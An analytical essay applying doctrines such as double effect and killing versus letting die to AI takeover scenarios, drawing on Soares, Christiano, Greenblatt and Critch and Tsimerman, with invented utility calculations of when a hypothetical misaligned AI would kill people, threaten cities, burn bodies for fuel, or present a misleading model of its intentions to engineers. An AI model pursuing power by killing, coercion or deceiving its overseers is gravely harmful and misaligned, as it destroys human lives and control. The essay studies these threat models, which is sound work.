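In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano adds that a weaker AI, one that could not simply overpower people, might threaten them to make them back down, and might carry out some of its threats.

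### What the deaths do for the AI

If the AI kills people because they might build a competitor, their deaths are a means. Any survivor with the right skills and equipment is still a danger, so the AI has reason to look for survivors. But it would also have reason to choose a substitute that takes fewer resources, such as confiscating every advanced computer chip. A commenter on Soares's post argued that guarding people would take few resources too, since several AI guards for each person would use little compared with keeping that person alive.

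If the AI encloses the sun, the deaths are a by-product. It would lose nothing if a few million people survived underground with heat from nuclear reactors, though that could change if it came to want their uranium.

Harvesting the biosphere for energy is a mixed case. An AI that clears forests and farmland for fuel starves people as a by-product, but one that harvests everything alive will burn people along with the trees. It then uses their bodies as a means, although it has no use for their *deaths*. If people could somehow supply the same energy and survive, that would serve its purpose equally well. Soares compares this with our treatment of cows, and says one big reason we haven't taken them all apart is that we don't yet know how to turn the parts into something more useful to us than a cow.

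A threat works best if people give in before anyone dies. If they refuse and the AI destroys a city, the deaths are a means of making its next threat believable. They only help if people know that the AI was responsible, since an earthquake that killed the same residents would not frighten anyone into obeying the AI. So if we test the AI's intention by guaranteeing an outcome, we have to guarantee that everyone sees the AI destroy the city. If we guaranteed only the residents' deaths, the AI would have as much reason to attack as before, and we might wrongly conclude that it did not intend to kill them.

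### People in the way and people put to use

Quinn distinguishes *eliminative* harm, which removes an obstacle, from *opportunistic* harm, in which the agent benefits from the victim's involvement. An AI that kills potential competitors does eliminative harm, because they are in its way. One that destroys a city to frighten everyone else does opportunistic harm, because it benefits from the residents' presence.

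The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a test for eliminative killing in *Sparing Civilians* (2015). As Walen (2017) reports it in *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Non-Combatants*, an eliminative killer pursues only goals that would have been just as easy to reach without the victim there. Killing soldiers to take a hill passes this test, because the hill would be just as easy to take if it were empty. So does killing civilians whom the enemy has placed around a target as human shields. Killing civilians to frighten their government fails it, because the killer could not do this without civilians.

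The test does not distinguish obstacles from bystanders. According to Tramel (2017), in a review also titled *Sparing Civilians*, diverting a trolley from five people onto one counts as eliminative killing, because the person at the switch would have been just as happy with an empty side track. That is true, but the man on the side track isn't in anybody's way. To distinguish him from the soldiers on the hill, we also have to ask whether the plan would go worse if he survived.

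| What the AI does | Does it lose anything if these people survive? | Would it do as well if they had never been there? | The harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| kills people who might build a competitor | yes | yes | eliminative |
| destroys a city to make other people surrender | yes | no | opportunistic |
| burns people's bodies as fuel | only the fuel | no | opportunistic, though death itself is useless |
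| encloses the sun | no | yes | a by-product |

In the second row, "these people" means the residents of the city. If nobody existed anywhere, the AI wouldn't need a surrender. The people who have to surrender are its obstacle, and it uses the residents to remove that obstacle.

The third row is open to a quibble. If people had never existed, the atoms in their bodies would still be in the soil, the air or some other animal, so perhaps the AI does not benefit from their presence. Tadros (2018), in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, uses a better word for this kind of killing, *manipulative*. Tadros thinks the main objection is that the killer uses people, whether or not they have created a new opportunity, and an AI that feeds people into a furnace plainly uses them.

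An AI that burns people's bodies for fuel can't excuse itself by pointing out that it wanted only the fuel. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, extends the doctrine to cover any agent who intends an effect on someone and believes that this effect is enough to cause them serious harm. An AI that intends to burn people's bodies presumably believes that burning kills them. The revised doctrine doesn't cover the AI that encloses the sun, because that AI doesn't intend to affect anyone.

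### An obstacle that has done nothing wrong

Many philosophers think that eliminative harm is easier to justify than opportunistic harm. On Lazar's account, as Tramel explains it, an opportunistic killer prefers a world that contains victims, while an eliminative killer would be happy never to have met them. Quinn found it offensive to presume that a victim is available for one's purposes, and someone who only wants a person gone does not seem to presume this. Lazar suggests that it might be permissible to kill one person eliminatively to save oneself and four others, but that opportunistic killing would have to save many more.

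This would make each killing by an AI that kills everyone as a precaution less objectionable than each killing by an AI that burns a few thousand people for fuel, but it would not make the precaution acceptable. If we apply Lazar's rough figure to eight billion people, which Lazar does not do, the AI would have to save some 32 billion others to justify killing them, and an AI that is protecting its share of the galaxy's resources is not saving anyone.

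The idea that eliminative harm is less objectionable also gets much of its appeal from cases in which the obstacle is an attacker or an enemy soldier. Hardly any of the people the AI would kill are like that, because people such as young children and most farmers are not going to build a superintelligence.

*On Killing Threats as a Means* (Ross 2015) recounts McMahan's case of an innocent obstacle. Someone fleeing a maniac has to cross a bridge, but a bystander is blocking it. Pushing the bystander off would be eliminative and obviously wrong. Jonathan Quong, who defends the distinction between eliminative and opportunistic killing, replies that this killing is really opportunistic, because the bystander has a rightful claim to the space they occupy, and the person who takes it is using something that belongs to the bystander to survive.

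If Quong is right, an AI that drove people off their land would be using them, even if it wanted only the land. The AI that burns their crops might be using them too, in which case the harm would no longer be a mere by-product. Ross doubts that people's rights over themselves extend to property in this way, and we can hardly claim to own the sunlight. Quong's reply also looks like an admission that being an obstacle does not make someone's killing easier to justify, since it gives innocent obstacles the same protection as people we use. What matters would then be whether they pose a threat.

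Foot's story of the man stuck in the cave mouth raises the same problem. Fischer and colleagues note that she told it in two versions. In one, the man's head is inside the cave, so he will drown with the others if they do nothing. In the other, his head is outside and rescuers will eventually free him. Blowing him up is much harder to defend in the second version because he would otherwise have lived. Humanity is like the man whose head is outside, except that the AI isn't drowning and people aren't blocking its way yet, though they might later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional doctrine forbids killing someone who is known to be plotting one's murder, so even a person in real danger may not strike this early.

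Tadros points out that one act can be harder to justify than another without being worse, when neither has any justification. Opportunistic killing is harder to justify in the sense that it requires a weightier good reason, but we can infer little from this about a killer whose reasons are all bad. Tadros also thinks that killing people wrongs them more gravely when it is done to stop them achieving something of great value to which they have committed themselves. Nazi soldiers who killed Allied soldiers were doing eliminative harm, but they were also prolonging the war and shielding a genocide. An AI that killed people to stop them regaining control of their future would be in much the same position. This seems the strongest reason not to treat eliminative killing by an AI as less serious than opportunistic killing.

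Ross goes further and denies that opportunistic killing is generally worse. Walen thinks that the killer's motives matter only a little. Suppose someone turns a trolley away from five people and onto one only because she hates the one, but would never have done it if it didn't save the five. Walen grants that she may act wrongly, but considers this a far smaller wrong than murder, because the act itself had a justification. Killing everyone on Earth has no justification, so by this reasoning the wrong is about equally grave whether the AI kills people because they are in its way or to use them as fuel.

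The AI's motive helps predict how many people will die and whether they can do anything about it. Walen notes that killing a few civilians may be enough to terrorize a population, but most civilians contribute so little to a war that an army would have to kill a great many to reduce the threat by much. Likewise, an AI that takes hostages needs most people alive so that they can surrender, and it has no reason to keep killing once they do. An AI that fears competitors has reason to continue until nobody is left who could build one. Surrender would satisfy it only if people could prove that they had become permanently harmless. An AI that kills people for fuel has no reason to stop if they surrender.

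### One attack, two diagrams

The counterfactual test can show whether the AI intends to kill its potential competitors. In this test, we guarantee an outcome and ask whether the agent still has reason to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI values its future at 100 if people are harmless and it has done nothing to make them so. If it leaves people alone, there is a 5% chance that they will build a competitor that takes everything, so this option is worth 95. An attack lowers the value of the AI's future by 1 but removes the danger, so attacking is worth 99, and the AI attacks.

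Suppose the attack is a lethal virus. In the diagram, one arrow runs from the attack to the deaths and another from the deaths to people's harmlessness. If we stipulate that the people die whatever the AI does, it has nobody to fear even if it leaves them alone, and it doesn't use resources on an attack. Leaving them alone is now worth 100 and attacking is worth 99. The AI no longer has a reason to attack, so it intended the deaths.

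Now suppose the AI destroys every power station and chip factory. Nobody can then build a competitor, but billions of people also die of cold, thirst and illness because they have no electricity. In this diagram, separate arrows run from the attack to harmlessness and to the deaths. If we guarantee only the deaths, leaving people alone is still worth 95, and the AI still attacks. If we guarantee harmlessness, leaving them alone is worth 100. The AI therefore intends to make people harmless, and the deaths are a by-product.

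The second diagram is accurate only if enough people would survive the attack to build a competitor if the factories somehow remained standing. If the attack kills everyone, people are harmless whether or not the factories are destroyed, so the diagram needs an extra arrow from the deaths to harmlessness. Leaving people alone would then be worth 100 if the deaths were guaranteed whatever the AI did, so the AI counts as intending the deaths. Yet it would have attacked even if it had expected everyone to survive, because destroying the factories was enough to make people harmless.

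| How the attack makes people harmless | Leaving people alone, with the deaths guaranteed | Attacking, if everyone survives | The deaths are |
|---|---|---|---|
| only by killing them | 100 | 94 | a means |
| only by destroying the factories | 95 | 99 | a by-product |
| in both ways, either of which is enough | 100 | 99 | intended under the test, but unnecessary |

(In the first row, an attack that everyone survives costs 1 and leaves the 5% danger in place, so it is worth 94.)

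The two questions give different answers in the last row because the deaths would be enough to achieve the AI's goal but aren't necessary for it. For people hiding in the hills after the attack, the more useful question is what the AI would do if everyone survived. The AI with the virus will hunt them down, but the AI that destroyed the factories has no reason to unless they start rebuilding.

The closeness problem therefore comes back as a question about which arrows to draw. An AI might release a virus that paralyzes everyone, so that they are harmless within an hour and die of thirst within days. If we draw arrows from the paralysis to harmlessness and from the paralysis to death, but none from death to harmlessness, the deaths are a by-product. If we draw one circle for "paralyzed and dying", the AI intends both. An AI that wanted to look good would choose the first diagram. The right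 diagram is the AI's own model of the world, but engineers would have to reconstruct it by examining the trained network or running experiments. They could, for example, simulate a world in which nurses keep the paralyzed people alive, and see whether the AI kills the nurses.

Soares calls the outcome overdetermined, because the AI has more than one reason to kill. If an attack in our example also lets the AI harvest the biosphere, which is worth another 2, attacking is worth 101. If we guarantee that people are harmless, leaving them alone is worth 100, so the AI still attacks. If we guarantee only the energy from the biosphere, leaving them alone is worth 97. The AI leaves people alone only if we guarantee both, which makes that option worth 102. It therefore intends both to remove the threat and to take the energy, just as the man who bombed a lunch table intended to kill both of the people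 eating there. People who dismantled their chip factories to save themselves would remove only one of the AI's reasons to attack.

### People who fight back

The by-product cases assume that people do not resist. Suppose an AI has no wish to attack anyone but builds so many factories that their waste heat begins to boil the oceans. Critics object that people would attack the factories, the power lines and the computers the AI runs on. Either they would win before the AI became too strong, or the AI would kill them to protect itself. On this view, there are few stable outcomes in which the AI kills billions of people incidentally and leaves the rest alone.

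With the same numbers, this could happen without any change in the AI's goals. Suppose that before the factories go up, people are mostly content, and the chance that they will take everything from the AI is only 0.5%. Leaving them alone is worth 99.5 and attacking is worth 99, so the AI leaves them alone. As the oceans heat up, people become desperate and that chance rises to 5%. Leaving them alone is now worth only 95, so the AI attacks. The deaths from the heat were a by-product, but they helped create the conditions in which the AI kills everyone else as a means.

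An AI could avoid this by disarming people without killing them. The critics reply that this would probably take more resources than killing them, so only an AI that cared at least a little about human lives would do it, and such an AI would be unlikely to let its factories kill billions. For the deaths to remain a by-product, the AI would have to overpower people almost instantly and care about them enough to disarm them rather than kill them, but not enough to stop its factories from killing them.

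The range of suitable AIs may be wider than that. Suppose that disarming people without killing them takes 2 units of resources instead of 1, that cooling the factories takes 10, and that the AI would give up at most 3 to spare everyone. It will use the extra unit to disarm people without killing them, then let them die in the heat because cooling the factories takes more than it is willing to give up. Many of us treat animals like this, in that we would brake for a hedgehog but wouldn't give up roads to save hedgehogs.

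The objection also depends on how much damage the resistance could do. If the AI is so far ahead that desperate people raise the danger only from 0.5% to 0.8%, leaving them alone is still worth 99.2. It then has no reason to fight them, and the deaths remain a by-product however hard people resist. The objection is strongest for an AI that is powerful enough to build the factories but still has something to fear from the people around them.

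Such an AI might not wait for the oceans to warm. If it can predict that its factories will make people desperate, it can also predict the 5% danger, and it may be easier to attack before anyone has a reason to resist. In that case, the AI would kill people to prevent them from objecting to the heat, before the heat itself could kill anyone.

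## A machine economy that stops growing food: killing and letting die

People who depend on machines for food could die without any machine attacking them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which this happens to almost everyone. ("Omnicide" means killing all or almost all people.) In it, robots become cheap and good company, and more and more countries give them legal rights. In 2030 they join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. Soon they do nearly all the work, buy most of what the economy produces and outnumber human voters.

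Land then earns more under solar panels than under crops, and one region after another stops farming. In some places, pollution toxic to people but harmless to machines also rises. People protest, but they no longer have the money or the votes to change anything. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years, most of the remaining people have starved or died of other side effects of the machine economy.

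### Was there any intent to kill?

Critch and Tsimerman classify such futures by whether an intent to kill caused the deaths. If none did, they call the omnicide unintentional. If one did, they ask whether states, institutions, individuals or an AI had it. They assign each scenario to the first category that fits. They call the famine unintentional because nobody in the story has the goal of killing people, although many accept the deaths as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress.

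The starvation is a by-product, since the panels would earn just as much if people could live without eating. But an English jury may find that a defendant intended a death he foresaw as virtually certain, and a side effect that people accept as inevitable seems to meet that standard. So "unintentional" is right only if it means that nobody *directly* intended the deaths.

It might still be hard to find a defendant. Suppose a thousand companies each own one of the farms that feed a region. When the first few farms close, people buy food from the others at slightly higher prices, so the owners who closed them can't be certain that anyone will die. The owners of the last few farms can be certain that people will die if they close, but by then other companies have caused most of the famine.

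Critch and Tsimerman also call an omnicide intentional if someone set out to kill only some people and almost everyone died as a result. They compare this to transferred intent, the legal doctrine that extends a murderer's intent to people who die as collateral damage. By this rule, Jack Gilbert Graham intentionally killed all 44 people on the aircraft he bombed, because he meant to kill his mother. But a man who bombs his own aircraft for the insurance, without aiming to kill anyone, would kill his passengers unintentionally. That seems a poor place to draw the line, because he is just as sure that they will die.

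The rule also makes the famine harder to classify. The machines intend to kill the violent protesters because the protesters are in their way. If the protesters never had a chance of winning, killing them makes no difference to the famine, which remains unintentional. But if they could have won back the farmland, their deaths are part of why everyone else starves, and the whole famine arguably becomes intentional.

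Calling the deaths unintended would not excuse anyone. Foot mentions real merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. Their customers' deaths were no part of their plan, but she thought both morality and the law would count the merchants as murderers. The owners of the last farms also know their customers will die, but they stop selling food rather than sell poison, and many people think this is a lesser wrong, or no wrong at all.

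### Starting a fatal sequence and letting one run

Foot thought there was something wrong with people in rich countries for letting others starve abroad, but that it would be nonsense to equate this with sending them poisoned food. She later explained the difference in *Killing and Letting Die*. A death usually results from a sequence of events, which an agent can start, keep going when it would have stopped, or only allow to run its course. In her example, rescuers in a jeep are racing to save five people from the tide. They may drive past someone else who needs help, but they may not drive over someone trapped on the road.

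Foot connected this to two kinds of rights: people have rights against interference, and sometimes also rights to goods or services. Interfering with someone usually takes more justification than withholding help. She added that we could not expose one person to deadly fumes while making something that would save many lives, even if the poisoning were only a side effect.

Her account separates deaths that Critch and Tsimerman group together. Machines that pollute the air start a fatal sequence, as the fumes do. But people get hungry every day whether or not there are any machines, and farming keeps them from starving, so machines that stop farming seem only to let people starve.

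The philosopher James Rachels argued in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. He is also known for a pair of cases. In the first, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the second, a man arrives intending to do the same, finds the boy already drowning and doesn't save him. The second man seems no better than the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Quinn replied that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns how much it takes to *justify* each. An unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to save can be equally bad.

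If Quinn is right, the machines can't justify their conduct just by showing that they let people die rather than killed them. They would also need a good enough reason, and cheaper electricity seems much too weak a reason if they owe people any help at all.

Quinn sorted cases by whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or an inaction, with one exception. Suppose you are on a train that will run over someone on the track, and you could stop it but don't because you want to reach your destination. Quinn thought that you kill this person by doing nothing, because the train is acting on your behalf. People who still own robots and let them cover the fields with panels for the sake of the profits would also be killing. Owners who had something else to do, and would not have minded if someone else had stopped the robots, would only be letting people die.

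### Whose safety net is it?

Some of the hardest cases involve removing something that keeps a person alive. On the usual reading of Foot, this is always letting the person die, because it only removes an obstacle to a sequence of events already under way. Quinn counts it as killing whenever it requires an action. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), rejected both views. He imagined someone who jumps from a burning building toward a safety net that a firefighter has set up. In his view, an enemy who pulls the net away kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, he lets the jumper die.

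McMahan proposed that removing protection counts as letting die only if two things are true:

- The agent who removes the protection also provided it.
- The protection still needs more from that agent, or has not yet started to work.

Otherwise, the victim was already safe without the agent's help, and removing the protection is killing.

The enemy's malice may be distorting our judgment here. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, removes it by imagining a man who takes a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. If the net is his own, he lets the jumper die, which is permissible, but if it belongs to the jumper, he kills the jumper, which is not. This suggests that the victim's claim to the net matters as well as the agent's motive. But Woollard notes that many people would call it murder if the man took away his own net only to protect its expensive frame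 from the heat. When a machine stops feeding people to save electricity, the case looks a lot like this one.

McMahan himself was not sure how much the distinction between killing and letting die matters morally. He found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the loss of a whole life.

### The patient the doctors could stop feeding

The House of Lords had to apply the distinction to a real patient in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993). Anthony Bland was 17 when a crush at the Hillsborough football ground in 1989 starved his brain of oxygen. He could breathe and digest food, but he was permanently unaware of anything, and nurses fed him through a tube. His family and his doctor wanted to stop the feeding, after which he would die of starvation in 10 to 14 days. A coroner warned the doctor that he might face prosecution, so the hospital asked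 the courts for a ruling.

All five judges in the House of Lords agreed that the doctors could stop. They did not get there by denying that the doctors intended his death. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that ending his life was "the whole purpose" of stopping the feeding. The doctors would not be guilty of murder because of two rules about conduct:

- **An omission is generally not a crime.** This is so even if the person intends the death.
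- **The exception is where the person has a duty to act.** In a 1918 case, *Gibbins and Proctor*, the courts convicted a woman of murder for withholding food from a helpless person in her care.

Bland was also helpless and in his doctors' care. Most of the judges distinguished his case because doctors may treat a patient who can't consent only if the treatment is in his best interests. Bland's doctors had reasonably concluded that it no longer was, so they had neither a duty nor a right to continue.

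Lord Browne-Wilkinson treated pulling out a tube or switching off a ventilator as an omission, though it looks like an act. He imagined a ventilator with a clock that someone must reset every 12 hours. Not resetting it would plainly be an omission, and he thought it would be intolerable for a murder charge to depend on which machine the hospital had bought. Foot had made the same point about a respirator that needs turning on each morning. Lord Goff added that an intruder who switched off the ventilator would be acting, because he would be interfering with treatment that somebody else was providing.

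The judges were uneasy about their own reasoning. Lord Browne-Wilkinson found it hard to give a moral reason why doctors could let a patient starve over several weeks but not give him a quick lethal injection. Lord Mustill called the law "morally and intellectually misshapen".

If we sorted these deaths by intent, we would put Bland's with the murders and the famine deaths with the accidents, but a court that asked about acts and duties might well do the opposite.

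### Three ways for an AI to leave a city without food

Suppose an AI could feed a city of two million people but uses the land or the electricity for something else. Whether the philosophers would call this killing or letting die depends on where the food had been coming from.

| What the AI does | Foot | Quinn | McMahan |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops running greenhouses that it built | letting die | letting die if it only stops working, killing if it demolishes them | letting die, unless they would have kept going without it |
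| takes over farms that people built, then demolishes them | letting die on the usual reading | killing | killing |
| never builds greenhouses that people have come to need | letting die | letting die | letting die |

The AI that built the greenhouses resembles the firefighter as long as the greenhouses need its daily work. If the greenhouses would have run untended for another twenty years, the residents were already safe, and taking the greenhouses apart is killing. A court might not care much about this difference. In *Bland*, Lord Keith said that someone who has taken on the care of a helpless person can't lawfully give it up without arranging for someone else to take over. So even if the AI is only letting people die, it might be doing what would be a crime for a human carer.

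An AI that seizes working farms and then demolishes them is more like Lord Goff's intruder. Woollard thinks even Foot should call this killing, because the farms belonged to the victims and would have fed them without the AI's help. The same is true if the AI dismisses the farmers and then merely stops work, because the farmers would have carried on.

In Critch and Tsimerman's story, however, the machines could buy the land. The two explanations of the safety net cases would then lead to different conclusions, because people would still have provided the protection, which is what matters for McMahan, but the machines would own it, which is what matters for Woollard. McMahan's criterion seems better. If someone bought the net while the jumper was in the air and carried it off, few of us would say that the sale had turned a killing into a failure to help. If ownership settled the matter, an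 AI with enough money could always turn a killing into a failure to help by buying the protection first.

When the AI never builds anything, it matters why people need its help. If a natural blight destroyed their crops, the AI is in the position of rich countries during a famine abroad. If its own pollution ruined the soil, its position is similar to a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia, in which someone poisons a teapot in the morning and could still warn the victim before he drinks the tea that afternoon. Keeping quiet differs from both a second poisoning and an ordinary failure to help. The philosopher Jason Hanna argues that the poisoner must warn the victim even if this means leaving five strangers to drown. But the poisoner may not run over an innocent person to get there in time. Likewise, an AI that ruined the soil should feed the people it has endangered before it helps others, but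 it may not kill anyone to do so.

### An agent with no way of doing nothing

All these accounts assume that we can tell whether an agent is doing something or only leaving things alone. The distinction is usually easy to apply to people, whose bodies can be at rest. It is less clear how to apply it to an optimizer, which compares whole courses of action.

Suppose the pumps in the AI's greenhouses run until they receive an order to stop. The AI compares two plans for the coming year. Feeding the city scores 100, and using the electricity elsewhere scores 130, so it orders the pumps to stop. Now suppose the pumps shut down every 12 hours unless they receive an order to continue. The scores are the same, so the AI sends no order. It has chosen the same plan for the same reason in both cases, and nothing in its calculation marks either plan as "doing nothing", though we may be tempted to say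 that it kills the residents in the first case and lets them die in the second.

Several philosophers have tried to define allowing harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without the agent. To apply this to an AI, we have to decide what "without" means, and for the pumps with timers the answer depends on what we decide:

- If the AI had never existed, people would have kept their own farms, so it did the harm.
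- If the AI had been switched off that day, the pumps would have stopped anyway, so it only allowed the harm.
- If the AI had carried on as it did the day before, everyone would have eaten, so it did the harm.

Asking what would have happened if the agent had never existed also gives the wrong answer in some cases where the agent is a person. In a case by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, a king's younger son squanders his inheritance and starves because his elder brother, now king, refuses to feed him. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well, but the elder brother clearly only lets him die.

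Engineers could choose a default against which to judge what the AI has done. Using the switched-off system is dangerous here, though it is the obvious choice because every machine has an off state. The more people depend on the AI for food, the more of them die when it is off, and the more deaths it can cause while counting as having done nothing. Comparing the AI with a world in which nobody built it avoids this problem, but after a few decades nobody could say how people would have fed themselves in that world.

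A rule that forbids killing but permits letting die would also be easy to get around. The AI could fit timers to the pumps on Monday, when this harms nobody, and fail to reset them on Tuesday. Neither step looks like a killing if we judge it separately. Engineers would have to apply the rule to the whole plan, and then it hardly matters which part was an omission.

There may be a deeper reason not to give machines this permission. One defense of it is that our bodies and belongings would not really be our own if we always had to use them to save others. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Frances Kamm's view that reasons of this kind, which depend on the agent's own point of view, might not apply to machines that have no experiences. Reasons that depend on the victim's moral status would still apply. A machine would then have the same duty not to kill as a person, but less freedom to stand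 by. (The robots in the famine story have won moral rights, so they might claim that freedom too.)

### Does dependence create a duty?

The most natural reply is that the AI must keep feeding people because they have come to depend on it. Parents and doctors have duties of this kind. A parent may not let a baby starve just because feeding it takes effort.

Dependence alone isn't enough, though. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined someone whose body has been connected, without their consent, to a dangerously ill person who will die if disconnected. The dependence is total, but Thomson thought there was no obligation to stay connected. Foot agreed that leaving could be reasonable. She allowed that we could call it killing, but what mattered to her was that it would only let a fatal sequence take its course. In a milder case of Quinn's, a man usually refuels his elderly neighbor's furnace before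 it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbor freezes to death. The man lets his neighbor die, but if he had no time to do both, we probably wouldn't blame him.

How the dependence arose seems to be what matters. The person in Thomson's story did nothing to cause it. An AI that undersold the farmers until they gave up, or encouraged a city to stop storing grain, is much more like someone who has taken charge of a patient. The fact that the residents would starve if the AI were switched off would be a poor excuse, because the AI helped to make them dependent on it.

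The AI's duty to supply food could end once people had the land, seed and time to grow their own, because Lord Keith's condition was that somebody else take over. In *Bland* the duty ended because feeding the patient no longer benefited him, but food would still benefit the two million hungry people.

The reply works best when a single AI runs the whole food supply, and is much weaker for the economy Critch and Tsimerman describe, which has many owners. A farmer who sells a field to a solar company doesn't usually owe the customers another harvest, because they can buy from someone else. If every owner reasons this way, the region can starve without anyone neglecting a duty. Lord Mustill thought it "quite unclear" when such duties arise even between two people.

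Only something like a government could have a duty to monitor the total food supply, and in the story most voters are robots by the time food runs short. Legislators would therefore have to act while most voters were still human. They could, for example, forbid anyone to take farmland out of use if the region would then grow and import less food than its people need. They would not have to decide whether closing a farm is killing.

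## Estimates of deaths after an AI takeover: whether the AI's intention matters

An economy run by machines could probably feed everyone on Earth with a tiny share of its output, so people might survive if the machines cared about them even slightly. Ryan Greenblatt used this idea in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) to estimate how many people would die if AI took over. The notes define a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power. All of Greenblatt's figures assume that this has happened, so they don't measure how likely it is.

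Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, on average, and would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He counts people as dead if the AIs change them into extremely different people without their informed consent.

AIs could kill people to win or keep power, or through industrial growth, for example by building until the oceans boil. They could also want people dead, perhaps because people featured so heavily in their training that the AIs developed strange preferences about them.

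| Route | Mostly a harm as | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | a by-product | 25% | 15% |
| A wish to kill | an end | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | a means | no figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row applies only if growth does not cause extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to a little under 25%. If people don't go extinct, Greenblatt expects about 35% of them to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the total expected deaths to about half of all people.

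Greenblatt called *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* low-effort and its topic very speculative. He has since become more pessimistic about growth. In a comment under the notes, he put the chance that growth kills more than half of all people at perhaps 35%, and the chance of something like extinction at perhaps 25%. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects about 89% of people to die after a takeover, partly because they would fight back and the AI would then exterminate them.

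The routes don't quite match the three kinds of harm. Greenblatt counts killing people who "mildly get in the way" as part of growth, but their deaths are a means of clearing the way. He also includes dismantling the biosphere for energy, which might involve burning people's bodies. But some deaths during a takeover would be by-products, such as those from cold and thirst after an AI destroys power stations to disarm people. We therefore can't add up the rows to find how likely the AI is to intend the deaths.

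### The price of sparing people

Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs could eventually use the resources of many galaxies, so they would lose well under a billionth of what they will eventually have. That is roughly the loss from moving people into shelters while the oceans boil. Keeping the Earth livable would cause a longer delay, perhaps as much as a year, but Greenblatt thinks the loss would probably still be less than a billionth.

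Paul Christiano made a similar argument in reply to Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing people could increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year in total. Most societies would spend far more than that to preserve the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

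A faint concern for people could therefore prevent deaths from growth, but it would usually be too weak to stop an AI from killing people to win power. Suppose an AI values its whole future at 100 and the survival of humanity at 0.001. If its factories threaten people and it would lose only a billionth of its future's value by sparing them, it spares them, because that loss is much less than 0.001. But if it is still fighting for control, and releasing a lethal virus would raise its chance of winning from 90% to 95%, that increase is worth 5 to the AI, so it releases the virus. To hold back, it would have to value humanity's survival 5,000 times as much as it does.

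By contrast, even a faint wish to kill could be enough to make an AI kill people. If killing them would bring the AI almost no gain or loss, a wish for their deaths worth 0.002 outweighs a concern for their survival worth 0.001. Christiano therefore thinks that even tiny preferences for or against human survival would matter more than the resources the AI could gain.

Whether an AI's faint concern for people is enough to save them depends on how much it would have to give up to spare them, which doesn't always depend on whether their deaths would be a means or a by-product. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could protect itself almost completely from people with less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI that strong could easily forgo killing people as a precaution, but a weaker AI might find it much harder to secure its power without killing them.

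Slowing growth can also put an AI at a serious disadvantage. If several AIs are at war, one that delays its factories by a few days may lose a large share of the universe to its rivals. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Greenblatt adds that AIs might be in too much of a hurry to wait a month, or might care slightly about people but never get around to protecting them, just as people and organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities.

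Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a faint reason to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that this reason is not enough, which leaves people about a 70% chance of surviving the AIs' growth. He raises this to about 75% because some AIs might care a great deal about people and others might not want to expand quickly.

### Whether an AI would care even a little

Soares replied that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, at least if the concern has to last as the AI becomes more capable. He thought an AI was moderately likely to care about something rather like people, but expected it to build an "optimized" imitation and let the real people die.

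*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops this reply. Suppose an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, a kind of worm, because they are the most numerous. Or it might preserve people but edit them to suit its other preferences, much as people who love nature might rid it of parasites.

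These examples, which the supplement offers as illustrations rather than predictions, show that concern for people can go wrong, but not how often it would. An AI trained on human writing could plausibly pick up the idea that one shouldn't kill people who want to live. That idea leaves less room for reinterpretation than a wish to make people happy. Greenblatt thinks AIs could easily pick up this kind of respect, since people have some of it, even toward strangers.

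A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that an AI that cares slightly about people may not give them even a small share of its resources. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than devoting 1% of the pantry to apples. Even a billionth of the universe could be a whole galaxy, and the AI may prefer to use it for something else.

Greenblatt answered that by faint concern he means a willingness to give up that billionth. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by how much good they do overall, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy. This is true of most of us, but the disagreement is then about how an AI's concern would change as it gained resources. If the AI values humanity as much as one star, it will kill everyone for a galaxy, however many other galaxies it has. If it would give up a fixed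 share of whatever it has, people become safer as its resources grow.

An AI might also spare people because somebody else wants them alive. It might expect to meet aliens who would give it something in return, or it might reason that distant civilizations would reward it even if it could never communicate with them, which philosophers call *acausal trade*. In a later comment, Greenblatt estimates about a 35% chance that AIs themselves care enough to spare people, and about a 75% chance that trade would give them enough of an incentive, provided that they are interested in such bargains and nobody outbids those who want people alive. Soares doubts that this reasoning works. If it does work, people could survive an AI that is indifferent to them, so an AI's own attitude to people isn't enough to predict whether they survive.

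Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements over these numbers should change what people do now, since a takeover would be terrible even if nobody died. But the routes call for different precautions. For example, protection against engineered pandemics could save many lives in a failed takeover attempt, even if another AI succeeded later. It would do little if the planet were about to become too hot to live on.

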